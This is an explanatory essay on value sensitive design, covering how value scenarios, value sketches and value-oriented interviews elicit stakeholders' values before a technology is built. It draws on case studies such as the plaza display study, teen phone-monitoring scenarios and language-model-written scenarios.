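# Value scenarios, value sketches and interviews: finding out what stakeholders value before a technology is built

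## Why and how designers ask about values before a technology exists

Value scenarios, value sketches and value-oriented interviews help designers find out what matters to the people a planned technology will affect, while the plan can still be changed. Many of those people will never use the technology. In the early 2000s, for instance, researchers at the University of Washington studied the idea of putting large screens in windowless offices to show live video of the fountain and plaza outside. The office workers are the users, and they may feel better for the view. But the screens also show them strangers crossing the plaza, who may not know the system exists.

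Friedman, Kahn and Borning recount in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* that the researchers noticed these passers-by while still planning their studies. The team surveyed 750 people in the plaza and interviewed 30 at length. More women than men were worried about their privacy, and the difference held whether the image would go to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would watch. The team was also running a laboratory experiment that measured heart rate and creativity in people who looked at the screen, but on its own it would not have revealed the passers-by's worries about privacy.

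### Early and late changes

The case for asking about values early rests on the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To steer a technology away from harm, people need to know what harm it will do while they can still change it, and they rarely do. At the start, designers can change almost anything but know little about the consequences. By the time the consequences are plain, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to alter the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol. By the time the trouble was clear, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

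Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless and advised developers to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that keeping decisions easy to correct costs money, and that a developer with no idea of the coming harms cannot tell how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, no one could have priced the monitoring of air pollution. Croy thinks foresight is a matter of degree. The effects of an electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car had been in 1908. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that recent writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but overlook much of Collingridge's other advice, such as keeping several technical options open.

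Asking people what they value partly helps with the early side of the dilemma. A passer-by cannot forecast how video displays will spread through a city, but she can say whether she would mind a stranger watching her, and why, and the designer can use that answer before anyone puts up a camera. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, concede that designers cannot anticipate all the ways in which people will adopt or subvert a technology. Friedman and colleagues therefore also recommend building systems that developers can alter after release, which comes close to Collingridge's own remedy.

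Designers can ask about values before a model has been trained. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (*From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, 2026) asked Los Angeles County residents about a planned phone app that would estimate a property's wildfire risk, partly from photographs of its exterior. Nobody had yet trained the app's model, so residents saw eight mock screens, one of them with a made-up risk score of 72 out of 100, give or take ten points. Thirty people answered a survey, and seven of them also joined an online town hall. Two thirds said they would be likely or very likely to use the app, and 64.3% named privacy and data security as a concern. The developers could still use these answers when deciding what data the app would collect. But no resident had received a score for their own house, and people may feel differently about a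 real score than a made-up one. Thirty respondents are also very few for a county of that size.

### Value sensitive design

The three methods developed within value sensitive design, an approach to designing technology that considers human values throughout the process. Friedman and Hendry trace the approach to a 1992 paper in which Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn analysed human agency and the responsible design of computer systems. Friedman first used the name in a 1996 article, and in 1999 Friedman, Kahn and the computer scientist Alan Borning set up a laboratory for it at the University of Washington. Philosophers and sociologists were already writing about computers and values, but in Friedman and Hendry's account no existing research community directly addressed the engineer's question of how to design for the full range of human values.

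In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) give the current working definition of a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with special attention to ethics and morality. In 1997 Friedman had a narrower definition, which covered human welfare and justice but excluded merely personal values such as choosing tea over soda. By 2006 Friedman and colleagues counted morning tea among the things people value. The current definition keeps that breadth but again emphasizes morality. Some moral philosophers find it underspecified, and other critics think it assumes too much agreement between cultures. Friedman and Hendry leave each project to specify the ethical ideas it relies on.

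Work in this tradition combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In a conceptual investigation, researchers analyze whom a technology will affect, which values are at stake, and what each value means. In an empirical investigation, they study people through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. In a technical investigation, they examine what a technology makes easy or difficult, or they build a better one.

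A project on browser cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, shows how the three inform one another. Friedman and colleagues describe how the team first worked out what informed consent requires: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They used these criteria to examine successive versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, and found that in 1999, as in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie without telling the user. They then modified the open-source browser Mozilla to display each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived. Evaluations during the project led them to revise their original analysis by adding minimal distraction as a criterion, because people who face constant requests for consent may start to accept or refuse without thinking.

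Value sensitive design also has terms for people like the woman in the plaza. A direct stakeholder is a person or group that uses or interacts with a technology, and an indirect stakeholder is one affected by it without using or interacting with it. Designers of medical record systems have often considered the doctors, nurses and insurers who would work with the records but thought too little about the patients described in them. One person can hold both roles. A police officer who records the street from a patrol car is a direct stakeholder, and becomes an indirect one when a colleague's camera records her on an evening walk. Since almost anybody could count as an indirect stakeholder of something, researchers have to choose whom to include, and *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) criticises this discretion.

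A value tension is a conflict or uneasy balance between values. It can arise between groups, as with the office worker's well-being and the passer-by's privacy, or within a single person. In their survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues illustrate a tension within one person with an imagined interview about video monitoring in an older person's home. The older person is happy for relatives to know that somebody is visiting, since it spares them worry, but does not want them to know who it is. Asked why, the person mentions a possible new friend and adds, "It's not their business." Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat such a tension as a constraint on the design and only rarely as a choice of one value over the other. In this case, a system that reported a visit without identifying the visitor might satisfy both wishes.

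### Values, preferences, needs, norms and requirements

The home monitor example also shows how values differ from preferences, needs, norms and requirements. Suppose the older person is a woman who lives alone. Her *value* is privacy, because she cares about deciding who knows about her friendships. A *preference* is something she likes but could give up without feeling wronged, such as having a black camera rather than a white one. A *need* is something whose absence would harm her, such as help soon after a fall. She has this need even if she dislikes thinking about falls. A *norm* is a rule that people in her circle expect one another to keep, such as that grown children phone before visiting. A *requirement* describes the system rather than the woman, for example that the monitor must report that a visitor is present but must not transmit the visitor's face. Her value of privacy might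 lead to several requirements, including an off switch.

These boundaries shift with circumstances. In an example that Friedman and Hendry repeat from Friedman's 1997 book, wearing a bathrobe is ordinarily a personal choice, but wearing one to a dignitary's funeral breaks a convention, and many people would also judge it morally wrong because it shows disrespect. The camera's colour could change category in the same way. If the woman wants a black camera because her visitors will notice it and know that they are on film, she is choosing the colour out of concern for their consent. The researcher has to ask for her reason, because a note that she "prefers black" would miss that value.

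### Representing values and eliciting them

Designers can *represent* values by writing down what they suppose will matter to people, or *elicit* them by getting people to express what matters to them. The two methods yield different evidence. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) contains a clear example of representing values. Before any interviews, the researchers listed values for the people who work with AI design tools and for those whom the resulting designs might affect. They drew on this list for their interview questions but did not treat it as data.

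It is sensible to use a list this way, but researchers may miss values that are not on it unless a participant raises them. Friedman and colleagues published a well-known list of thirteen values often at stake in system design, from human welfare to environmental sustainability. They warn that such a list is incomplete and that people can misuse it to favour its contents over other values. In the plaza study, the researchers could work out for themselves that privacy was at stake, but they needed the survey to learn how the concern differed between women and men.

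Finding out what people value takes more than asking them directly. Friedman and colleagues point out that people cannot directly reflect on many of the concepts they hold, so a question like "What is privacy?" may reveal little. They suggest giving people something specific to reason about, such as a hypothetical situation, an everyday event or a task.

A value scenario is a short story about a technology in use that shows its effects on stakeholders, values and society over time. A value sketch is a drawing or marked map in which a participant shows what matters about a technology or the place where people use it. In a value-oriented interview, the researcher asks whether a feature is all right or not all right and why, and follows up on whatever the participant raises.

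Friedman and colleagues class interviews as a way to elicit values, and scenarios and sketches as ways to both represent and elicit them. What designers can learn from a scenario or sketch therefore depends on who made it. Researchers who write a story about a father secretly tracking his son's phone are recording their own conjecture about such families, whereas a story that a homeless young person writes about phones and safety is evidence of what that person thinks important.

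### From answers to data

Before researchers can count how many participants appealed to privacy in their stories, drawings and interviews, they need a coding manual, a set of written categories for classifying the material. Each category has a label, a definition and usually up to three sample responses. The researchers develop the categories partly from the material and partly from their prior analysis of the subject. The manual for the plaza study was 36 pages long. Its privacy category covers appeals to a person's claim or right to decide what others learn about them, with samples such as "because it's your personal thoughts and feelings". Its property category includes the remark that somebody might have a right to film "since it's university property". Researchers can code drawings the same way, and a study of how people picture a secure web connection used a ten-page manual.

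If the definitions are clear, two people who apply them separately should mostly reach the same result. The simplest check is the share of answers on which they agree, but some of that agreement would arise by chance, especially when one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Jacob Cohen published it in 1960 in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, which studies of values still cite, *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) among them. The formula is

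kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two coders read 200 answers and decide for each whether it appeals to privacy.

| | Coder B: privacy | Coder B: not privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: privacy | 135 | 5 | 140 |
| Coder A: not privacy | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The coders agreed on 135 + 45 = 180 answers, so observed agreement is 0.90. Coder A chose "privacy" for 70% of the answers and coder B for 75%. If they had assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would have chosen "privacy" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 of the answers and "not privacy" for 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, so chance agreement is 0.60. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75, which means the coders achieved three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance.

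The correction for chance can be large. If each coder had chosen "privacy" for 190 of the 200 answers, chance agreement would be 0.905. The same observed agreement of 0.90 would then give a kappa slightly below zero, which is no better than random labelling.

Even a high kappa shows only that the coders were consistent. One participant in the plaza research said of being watched, "I feel a different property right", and the manual gives this remark as an example of the property category. Two coders who follow the manual will both put it there, even if the category is wrong. The speaker may have used the closest legal term for discomfort at being looked at, which might belong under privacy. An interviewer would have had to ask what the speaker meant.

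## Value scenarios: stories about a technology in use

Planners wrote stories about the future long before value sensitive design existed. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the 1950s, when people used short narratives in military planning, policy analysis and business strategy. Software designers adopted it later. In scenario-based design, the subject of a 1995 book edited by the computer scientist John Carroll, a designer describes a person using a system to get something done. The description is in everyday language, so the people who will have to live with the system can understand it and object to it.

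Such a story usually covers one feature and the few minutes in which somebody uses it. Lisa Nathan, Batya Friedman and colleagues wanted stories that went further. In a short paper of 2007 they proposed the value scenario, with one example about avoiding crime in a city and another about social robots. It has five elements:

- *Stakeholders*: the story includes people who never touch the technology as well as its users.
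- *Pervasiveness*: the technology has spread well beyond its first customers.
- *Time*: months or years have gone by and the novelty has worn off.
- *Systemic effects*: the technology interacts with whatever surrounds it, such as laws, markets and other products.
- *Value implications*: the technology supports some values and undermines others, as the stakeholders themselves see it.

Nathan, Friedman and colleagues (2008), in *Envisioning systemic effects on persons and society throughout interactive system design*, complained that designers had few methods for thinking about long-term effects. A designer should discover systemic effects by working through their four criteria: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness. The same criteria underlie the Envisioning Cards, a set of 32 cards with pictures and short exercises for design teams.

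### One product, two stories

Suppose a company plans an AI app called PlainLetter, which turns a spoken grumble into a formal letter to the local council. An ordinary use scenario might run like this:

> The street lamp outside Ruth's house has been dark for a week. She opens PlainLetter and complains about it out loud for half a minute. The app asks which side of the road the lamp is on, finds the department that looks after lighting, and drafts a letter that cites the council's repair deadline. Ruth changes "demand" to "request" and sends it. Four days later an engineer mends the lamp.

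The developers can learn a good deal from this. The app needs a directory of council departments, it has to know about deadlines, and Ruth must be able to edit the draft. But Ruth is the only person in the story with anything at stake. A value scenario for the same app might continue:

> Ruth liked PlainLetter so much that she told the whole street about it. Two years on, most households in town have it. Her neighbour Tomasz repairs motorcycles in his yard on Saturdays. People used to lean over the fence and ask him to stop by five, and he did. Now he gets formal notices from the council, three since Easter, each quoting noise rules he has never heard of. He doesn't know who complained, and he has stopped saying good morning to anyone. At the council, Leila used to read forty letters a week. She now gets six hundred, all polite and well argued, and she can't tell from the writing who is desperate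 and who is merely annoyed. Her manager buys a program that ranks letters by how closely they match the regulations. Mr Osei, who is eighty-one and writes by hand, reports damp in his bedroom in October. He doesn't cite a regulation, and no inspector comes until March. Ruth wrote one of the letters about the motorcycles. It took her less than a minute, and she thought it was kinder than having a row. She would like to tell Tomasz, but she has left it too long.

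Tomasz, Leila and Mr Osei never open the app, so all three are indirect stakeholders. One letter from Ruth would not have troubled Leila, but six hundred letters a week change her job. The ranking program is a systemic effect, because the council buys it to deal with the number of letters and it then disadvantages anyone who writes without the app. Ruth gets a hearing from the council more easily but loses some of her neighbours' goodwill. She also has a value tension of her own, between avoiding a quarrel and being honest with Tomasz.

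The second story suggests changes that the first could not. The app could treat a complaint about a person differently from a complaint about a lamp, and suggest talking to the person before it drafts anything. The council could set aside time for handwritten letters. That would change policy rather than software, but value sensitive design counts both as part of the design.

A value scenario can be short. *Methods*, a chapter in a University of Washington guide to teaching technology policy, often has students write one in about 200 words. The story should have a protagonist with a background and a goal, some obstacles, and a resolution that may be unsatisfactory. The guide suggests that readers then underline the values and stakeholders in it.

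However, nobody has asked any stakeholders anything yet. Tomasz's hurt feelings are invented, and a real person in his position might rather get a notice from the council than have a neighbour talk to him over the fence.

### Parents, teenagers and phones

In *Parenting from the Pocket*, Czeskis, Dermendjieva and colleagues (2010) studied phone technology for keeping teenagers safe, at a time when companies were advertising driver monitors and internet trackers as useful or even necessary for good parenting. The researchers wrote some 20 value scenarios, each built around a different combination of elements from their conceptual analysis, before interviewing the kind of people who appeared in them.

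Friedman and colleagues reprint one of them, "One Dad's Dilemma". Paul is bringing up his fourteen-year-old son Ben alone in a suburb of San Jose. They are close, but since Ben started high school he has been out more and talks less. Paul's colleague Betty monitors her daughter with PhoneTracker, an app her husband secretly installed on the girl's phone. It lets a parent read the child's text messages and switch on the microphone without the child noticing. When Betty read that a party was likely to be rough, she arranged a family gathering for the same night. She tells Paul that any parent who doesn't use such a tool is negligent.

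Paul is appalled at first, but after a while he installs the app too. For months he finds nothing that contradicts what Ben tells him, and checking becomes a comfort. He also learns things about Ben's best friend Jon that Jon's parents probably don't know, and wonders whether he should tell them. Then Ben catches him on the website. Ben storms out and throws his phone away the next day, and their relationship never quite recovers.

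Besides the obvious tension between a parent's wish for safety and a teenager's privacy, the story contains some less obvious ones. Paul misses Ben but has no particular reason to fear for him. The app gives Paul a one-sided feeling of closeness, and when Ben finds out, their real closeness is destroyed. Jon is an indirect stakeholder because another boy's father learns about his private life, although neither Jon nor his parents agreed to it. Friedman and colleagues read Betty's remark about negligence as a sign of a systemic effect, a change in what society expects of a good parent. That change would put pressure even on parents who dislike the app.

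Another scenario is much more positive. Fifteen-year-old Naomi takes a bus after dark. A man stares at her, gets off at her stop and seems to follow her, but she doesn't think she can call the police over a feeling. Her mother later hears of uSafe, a service where Naomi could send texts and photographs as possible evidence. The service keeps them for six months and releases them only under a court warrant. Naomi likes it because she decides when to use it.

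Naomi and her parents want a way for her to signal to them, but nobody can see what she sends without a warrant, so it is unclear how her parents would know, at least in the shortened version of the story that *Methods* prints. The story also leaves out the effect on the man on the bus, who may have done nothing wrong and whose picture could stay on a server for half a year. The researchers wrote a third story about an in-car camera that captures a sensitive image of a girl called Tiffany.

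The team then interviewed nine teenagers and their parents, 18 people in all. The interviewers asked whether information about a teenager should reach somebody else always, never, or depending on what the information was, who would receive it, whether the teenager would know and whether there was an emergency. Participants answered first as direct stakeholders, such as the parent of a teenager with the app, and then as indirect ones, such as the parent of that teenager's friend.

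Czeskis and colleagues report that people judged information about a teenager's inner state, such as mood, significantly differently from information about the surroundings, such as location. People's judgments also differed significantly between emergencies and ordinary days, and between sharing that the teenager knew about and sharing in secret. The researchers concluded that a phone should protect a teenager's information strongly in ordinary situations and expose it at once in an emergency. They also advised designers on false alarms, deleting old data, and teenagers in abusive households, for whom an alert to a parent could be dangerous.

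The interviews partly supported the scenarios. Secrecy causes the disaster in Paul's story, and it mattered to the families as well. Their answers, like Naomi's story, depended on the difference between an ordinary evening and a frightening one. The interviews also added a distinction between mood and location, which Paul's story never separates because PhoneTracker gives him everything at once. But the same researchers wrote the stories and then the questions. If they asked about secrecy because they had already imagined Ben's anger, their questions partly produced the agreement between story and interview. Eighteen people are also too few to show how common any of these views is.

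Interviews also could not test the forecasts in "One Dad's Dilemma" that parents would monitor in secret, that children would feel betrayed, and that monitoring would become a duty. There is some later evidence on each. *The trust factor in parenting online kids* (Collier, 2012) reports a study by the Family Online Safety Institute in which 70% of parents checked the text messages on their teenagers' phones, but only 30% of teenagers knew about it. That fits the forecast of secret monitoring, although some of those teenagers may not have noticed checks that their parents never hid.

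As for betrayal, the Digital Wellness Lab describes research on children's reviews of monitoring apps. The children used words like "stalking" and were angry that their parents had not trusted them when they could have talked to them instead. Their reviews are very close to Ben's outburst, but angry users are more likely than contented ones to write a review.

Betty's forecast has weaker support. In mid-2024, Kantar surveyed 3,009 parents and the same number of teenagers in the United States, Brazil and Germany, and found that parents gave high priority to safety but also to teaching independence. Parents who thought as Betty does would be unlikely to give independence such high priority.

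### Who writes the story

Seven researchers wrote the stories about Paul and Naomi, and Ben might have written them quite differently. When a stakeholder writes the story, their choices of who the hero is, what goes wrong and who gets the blame are evidence of what they consider important.

Researchers more often write the stories themselves. Barnett and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of computer scientists, for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology. They kept 59 of the 555 records, and 40 of those appeared between 2022 and 2024. The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to gather stakeholders' needs and values, and 12 of these papers concerned AI. The aim of another 12 papers was to help marginalised groups imagine technologies of their own.

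The reviewers also sorted the papers by how much say the participants had. Three had no participants besides the researchers. The other 56 divide as follows:

| Level of participation | What participants do | Papers | Who wrote the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rate, rank or comment on what researchers offer | 21 | Experts 19, experts with non-experts 2 |
| Include | Alter the researchers' options or give feedback that can change outcomes | 13 | Experts 3, non-experts 2, both 6, language models 2 |
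| Collaborate | Take part in creating scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 | Experts 5, non-experts 5, both 7 |
| Own | Create the scenarios and decide on the outcome | 5 | Non-experts 5 |

Consultation was the most common level, and Barnett and colleagues note that it tended to go with the aim of gathering needs and values. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use scenarios as evidence, because people who rate a finished story can say how much each part troubles them but have little opportunity to add what the author left out. If the developers of PlainLetter had not thought of Mr Osei, they would not have learned about people who write by hand from a thousand ratings of Ruth's story.

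Some papers show how researchers can give up more control. In one, social housing tenants adapted a researcher's story about smart home devices, then imagined the devices in their own homes. In another, members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their community as a group and discussed which technologies would help them.

The counts describe scenario methods in general and may be less informative about value scenarios. "Value scenario" was not among the search terms, and the reviewers excluded 167 records for not being full research articles.

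Large numbers of stakeholders can also write scenarios. In a survey for *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger had 119 people write stories about the harm that generative AI might do in the news and what might reduce it. The writers were people who follow the news, develop the technology or create content. The researchers then coded each story for the harms, the remedies, and the people who caused or prevented the harms. They also asked respondents what they thought of a rule in the draft European AI Act that would require companies to disclose when AI had produced something.

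The stories described harms well beyond false news, including harms to work, well-being, security and social cohesion. Some harms appeared in one group's stories but not in another's, which is a good reason to ask more than one group. A group may still care about a harm it left out, because a short story has room for only one or two. A journalist who writes about losing her job may be just as worried about forged videos. Counting how often each harm appears therefore measures what comes to mind first. The survey also asked only for negative effects, so its results cannot show whether people expect more harm than good.

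*My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), by the same three researchers, addressed some of this. For the study, 106 Americans wrote stories about personal chatbots, choosing either a desirable or an undesirable future. They then explained why the effects in their story mattered and how these related to their own values. The explanations are important because a plot may reflect storytelling conventions more than the writer's values. Someone may write about a chatbot that turns on its owner because such stories end that way in films. Asked why the effects matter, the same person might talk about an elderly aunt who has nobody else to talk to, which is much better evidence of a value than the plot is.

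### Stories written by language models

A workshop with stakeholders takes weeks to arrange, while a language model can produce a hundred stories in minutes. Jung, Seo and colleagues explored using language models to generate value scenarios in *Toward Value Scenario Generation Through Large Language Models* (2023). Another advantage, according to Barnett and colleagues, is that a model can rewrite the same story under many conditions. For example, a team could keep Ruth and Tomasz and change only whether the council tells Tomasz who complained.

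*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) compared the harms that crowd workers and a language model came up with for five AI systems. The researchers wrote short vignettes that named a system, a way it might go wrong and a person the fault would affect, and the crowd workers and the model filled in the harm. The pooled collection of 4,113 harms was more varied than either the crowd's or the model's alone, so the model added something but would have been a poor substitute for the people.

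Another study suggests that people's writing may become less varied when a model helps them. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), had 293 people write very short stories, some of them with ideas from the model GPT-4. Readers found the assisted stories better written and more creative, but those stories were also more like one another. A researcher who collects scenarios written with such help to find out how people differ would miss some of the differences.

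In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used model-written stories to judge the transparency rule of the European AI Act. They took the harms from the earlier research on news and had GPT-4 write a story of about 300 words for each, set in the United States in 2029. They asked for characters and a plot, but no solutions, no analysis at the end and no characters who reflect on what the story means. GPT-4 then wrote a second version of each story in which the rule was in force. The researchers had 234 people rate the stories for severity, plausibility, the scale of the harm and its effect on vulnerable groups. The raters saw the rule as effective against harms to work and well-being, but largely ineffective against harms to security and social cohesion.

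These ratings are evidence of how real people react to a vivid case, but much weaker evidence of how well the law would work. The second version, written by GPT-4, already contained an assumption about how well the rule worked, so a rater who found the harm milder there may only have understood the story correctly. The stories also cannot show how often a harm would occur, because the prompt required one in every story.

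In later work the researchers gave the model's stories a more modest role. Members of the public read them to understand the harms, then proposed their own policies. The story serves as a prompt, and the readers' proposals are the data. This use seems sound, but the model's output still determines which harms people think about, so researchers should also ask what the story left out.

Models have become much better writers since GPT-4, and a current one would probably produce a more convincing Mr Osei. But he would still be a composite of what people have written about old men and councils, so a designer who wants to know how real 81-year-old men feel about the council has to ask some of them.

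### Vivid stories and probability

The better a story is, the more likely its events may seem. Adding an event to a story can only make the whole less probable, because every world in which A and B both happen is also a world in which A happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one of their experiments, 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 congress estimated the chance of an event in the following year. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the other considered a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The second group's average estimate was higher, at 0.47% against 0.14%. The invasion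 gave the break in relations a cause, which made it easier to imagine.

"One Dad's Dilemma" is a chain of this sort. Suppose, with made-up figures, that half of parents in Paul's position would give in to a colleague like Betty, 40% of those would install the app in secret, 30% of the secret installers would be found out, and half of the discoveries would do lasting damage. The chance of the whole story is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%. Someone who has just read about Ben throwing his phone away may well estimate a higher chance.

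Defenders of scenarios can answer that the stories were never meant as forecasts. The designer wants to know whether a father's secret reading would matter to people if it happened, and people can judge that without knowing how often it will happen. This answer is convincing on that point, but designers have limited time and money. To decide which harm to prevent first, they also need to know how likely each one is, and they may have only the stories to go on.

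Two precautions help. One is to write several stories with different endings, as Czeskis and colleagues did with Paul and Naomi, so that readers don't think only of one outcome. The other is to ask for frequencies instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman had people estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for the second group, which is impossible. When asked how many men out of 100, only about 25% made the mistake. A designer could ask how many of 100 families with PhoneTracker would end up like Paul's and Ben's.

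A vivid story can also correct an underestimate. Before reading it, many developers would put the chance of harm to Jon, the son's best friend, at zero, because they had never thought of him. Even if the story makes them overestimate that harm for a while, they may be better informed than they were before.

### Imagined futures and present problems

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to moral reflection on imagined technology. *If and Then* (2007), his critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, describes a typical mistake in such arguments. A writer begins by saying that if it became possible to enhance the human brain with tiny machines, certain consequences would follow. By the next paragraph, the writer has dropped the "if" and treats the consequences as needing attention now. Nordmann regards ethical concern as a scarce resource, and thinks that people who devote it to remote possibilities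 neglect the decisions they already face.

Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that a ban on speculation would rule out some of the most important ethical projects and leave science without ethical guidance at the stage when guidance could still influence it. She would set priorities by what is most valuable, and a remote possibility can deserve attention if enough depends on it. The Collingridge dilemma supports her reply.

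The more a value scenario's moral problem depends on the imagined technology, the more Nordmann's objection damages it. The problem in "One Dad's Dilemma" depends very little on PhoneTracker. Parents could already buy tools to monitor their children in 2010, and Ben's complaint is that his father read his messages in secret, which a father can do by picking up an unlocked phone. If PhoneTracker had never come to market, what the researchers learned about secrecy would still have applied to the products on sale. A story about a household robot with feelings would be more vulnerable to the objection, because most of its lessons would apply only if someone built such a robot.

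Nordmann's point about scarce attention still applies, even to modest stories. Instead of spending an afternoon inventing Leila's six hundred letters, the developers of PlainLetter could have phoned a council and asked how its post has changed since residents began drafting complaints with chatbots.

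## Value sketches: drawings as evidence of what people value

A person may know that a street makes her uneasy without being able to explain why, but she can at least mark on a map where the unease begins. Value sketches rely on this ability. Friedman and colleagues say that participants "show" what matters to them rather than "tell" it.

### City maps and photographs

The idea is older than value sensitive design. In *The Image of the City* (1960), the American planner Kevin Lynch reported on interviews with about 60 people in Boston, Jersey City and Los Angeles. He asked them to sketch a quick map of the city centre, as if for a stranger, and to describe journeys through it, including how they felt along the way. He sorted what they drew and mentioned into paths, edges, districts, nodes and landmarks. Their mistakes were informative too. Bostonians, for example, knew Boston Common well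 but had trouble with its five-sided shape.

Lynch wanted to know how easily people can picture a city, so his maps are evidence of what people notice and remember. Somebody can picture a car park without caring about it, so he still had to talk to people to learn what they liked.

A few years earlier, the photographer and anthropologist John Collier had compared interviews with and without photographs in the Maritime Provinces of Canada. People gave longer and more precise answers when the interviews included photographs. Social scientists now call this technique photo elicitation. Value sketches use drawings in much the same way, to give the participant and the researcher something to talk about.

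Drawing also makes people decide details that they could leave out of a sentence. Someone can say "My messages are encrypted" without saying where the encryption happens, but to draw it they have to put it somewhere, whether on the phone, along the line or in an office in between. Spero, Stojmenović and colleagues chose diagrams for a study of how people understand malware because verbal reports can lose spatial information of this kind. In *If HTTPS Were Secure, I Wouldn’t Need 2FA*, Krombholz, Busse and colleagues give another reason to use drawings, which is that people's tacit knowledge of technology guides their decisions but is hard for them to put into words.

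Some laboratory evidence suggests that drawings capture what people have in mind but have not said. *Characterizing internal models of the visual environment* describes an experiment in which people looked at pictures of scenes with one quarter hidden, and later drew what they thought was there. Basic visual features of the drawings predicted activity in the part of the visual cortex that responds to the hidden quarter. But expecting to see a tree in a scene is very different from valuing privacy, so the experiment leaves open whether drawings also capture values.

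### From the prompt to the coding manual

A researcher who wanted the older woman with the home monitor to sketch where a camera would be acceptable would first have to choose a prompt. "Draw privacy" would encourage her to draw a symbol. Oates and colleagues gave people a similar task in *Turtles, Locks, and Bathrooms* (2018), and the title lists some of what those people drew. "Draw your flat and shade the parts a camera could film" would produce a drawing more specific to her.

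A single drawing prompt may not be enough. Krombholz and colleagues studied how people understand HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. In pilot interviews, they asked participants to draw how an encrypted message is sent and how a site is visited over HTTPS. They learned too little from the results, so they added a third drawing task about online banking. Online banking is technically almost the same as online shopping, but people tend to take its security more seriously.

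The materials also affect what people draw. A participant given a blank sheet decides what belongs in the picture, so she may include the stairwell where her neighbours pass. With a printed floor plan, she doesn't have to draw the layout, but the stairwell will be missing unless the researcher thought to include it.

She shades the hall and the living room and leaves the kitchen white. If the researcher asks why, she might say that visitors always end up at the kitchen table, which connects the unshaded kitchen to her friendships. A researcher who didn't ask might assume that she is embarrassed about the washing-up. The researcher should also ask about anything missing from the sketch, such as the bedroom, which she may have left out because it felt too private to mention or because she ran out of paper.

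Some researchers collect the explanation while the participant draws. Krombholz and colleagues had people think aloud, which preserves their hesitations and changes of mind. Woelfer (2015), in *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design?*, collected the explanation in writing. Homeless young people answered questions based on the Envisioning Cards, made a drawing about music in their lives, and then wrote a story to go with it. They produced 129 drawings and stories.

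In one story, Tommy, a young man, has lost his mother, his home and his girlfriend. Outreach workers in Seattle give him a music player, and he puts on a punk song about a dead girlfriend. The song gives him the energy to walk to a support agency and ask for a counsellor. While he and the counsellor talk, he flicks through songs, each a little more cheerful than the last. A drawing of a young man with headphones could show that he likes music, but it takes the story to explain that music helps him ask for help and that a gloomy song helped him more at first than a happy one.

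Woelfer also asked the young people for explicit permission to use their work in research and exhibitions, and let elected youth councils vote on whether each study could go ahead. Such consent is especially important for drawings, because researchers like to reprint them and a friend of the participant may recognise them.

Finally, the researchers code the drawings, either separately from what participants said or together with it. Krombholz and colleagues coded the two together. Two coders looked at each drawing while reading the transcript aloud, and assigned codes to statements in context instead of to single objects on the page. This makes a scribble easier to understand, but the drawing is no longer independent evidence, because the coders already know what the person who drew it said about it.

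### What people drew for a secure connection

In the main study of web security, *Users' conceptions of web security* (2002), Friedman, Hurley and colleagues interviewed 72 people for two hours each. A third of them lived in rural Maine, a third in a New Jersey suburb of professional people, and a third in a high-tech part of California. They judged whether web connections were secure, gave their reasons, and drew what a secure connection meant to them. The researchers built separate sets of categories for coding the spoken reasoning, the evidence people relied on, and the drawings.

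The drawings that Friedman and colleagues later reprinted include two conceptions of a secure connection. In one drawing, encryption protects information while it travels. In the other, a box surrounds a particular place on the web, and whatever is inside the box is safe. The first drawing is right, because a secure connection stops eavesdroppers from reading what passes between the browser and the site but does not limit what the site's owner does with it afterwards.

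Many participants in all three communities misjudged whether a connection was secure. Ian G (2005), discussing the paper on a mailing list about Mozilla browser security, put the failure rate for recognising an insecure connection at 40–50% and said the drawings suggested that over half of the participants misunderstood what "secure connection" meant. These are one reader's figures, and the test used static pages in isolation, so people might do better in ordinary browsing.

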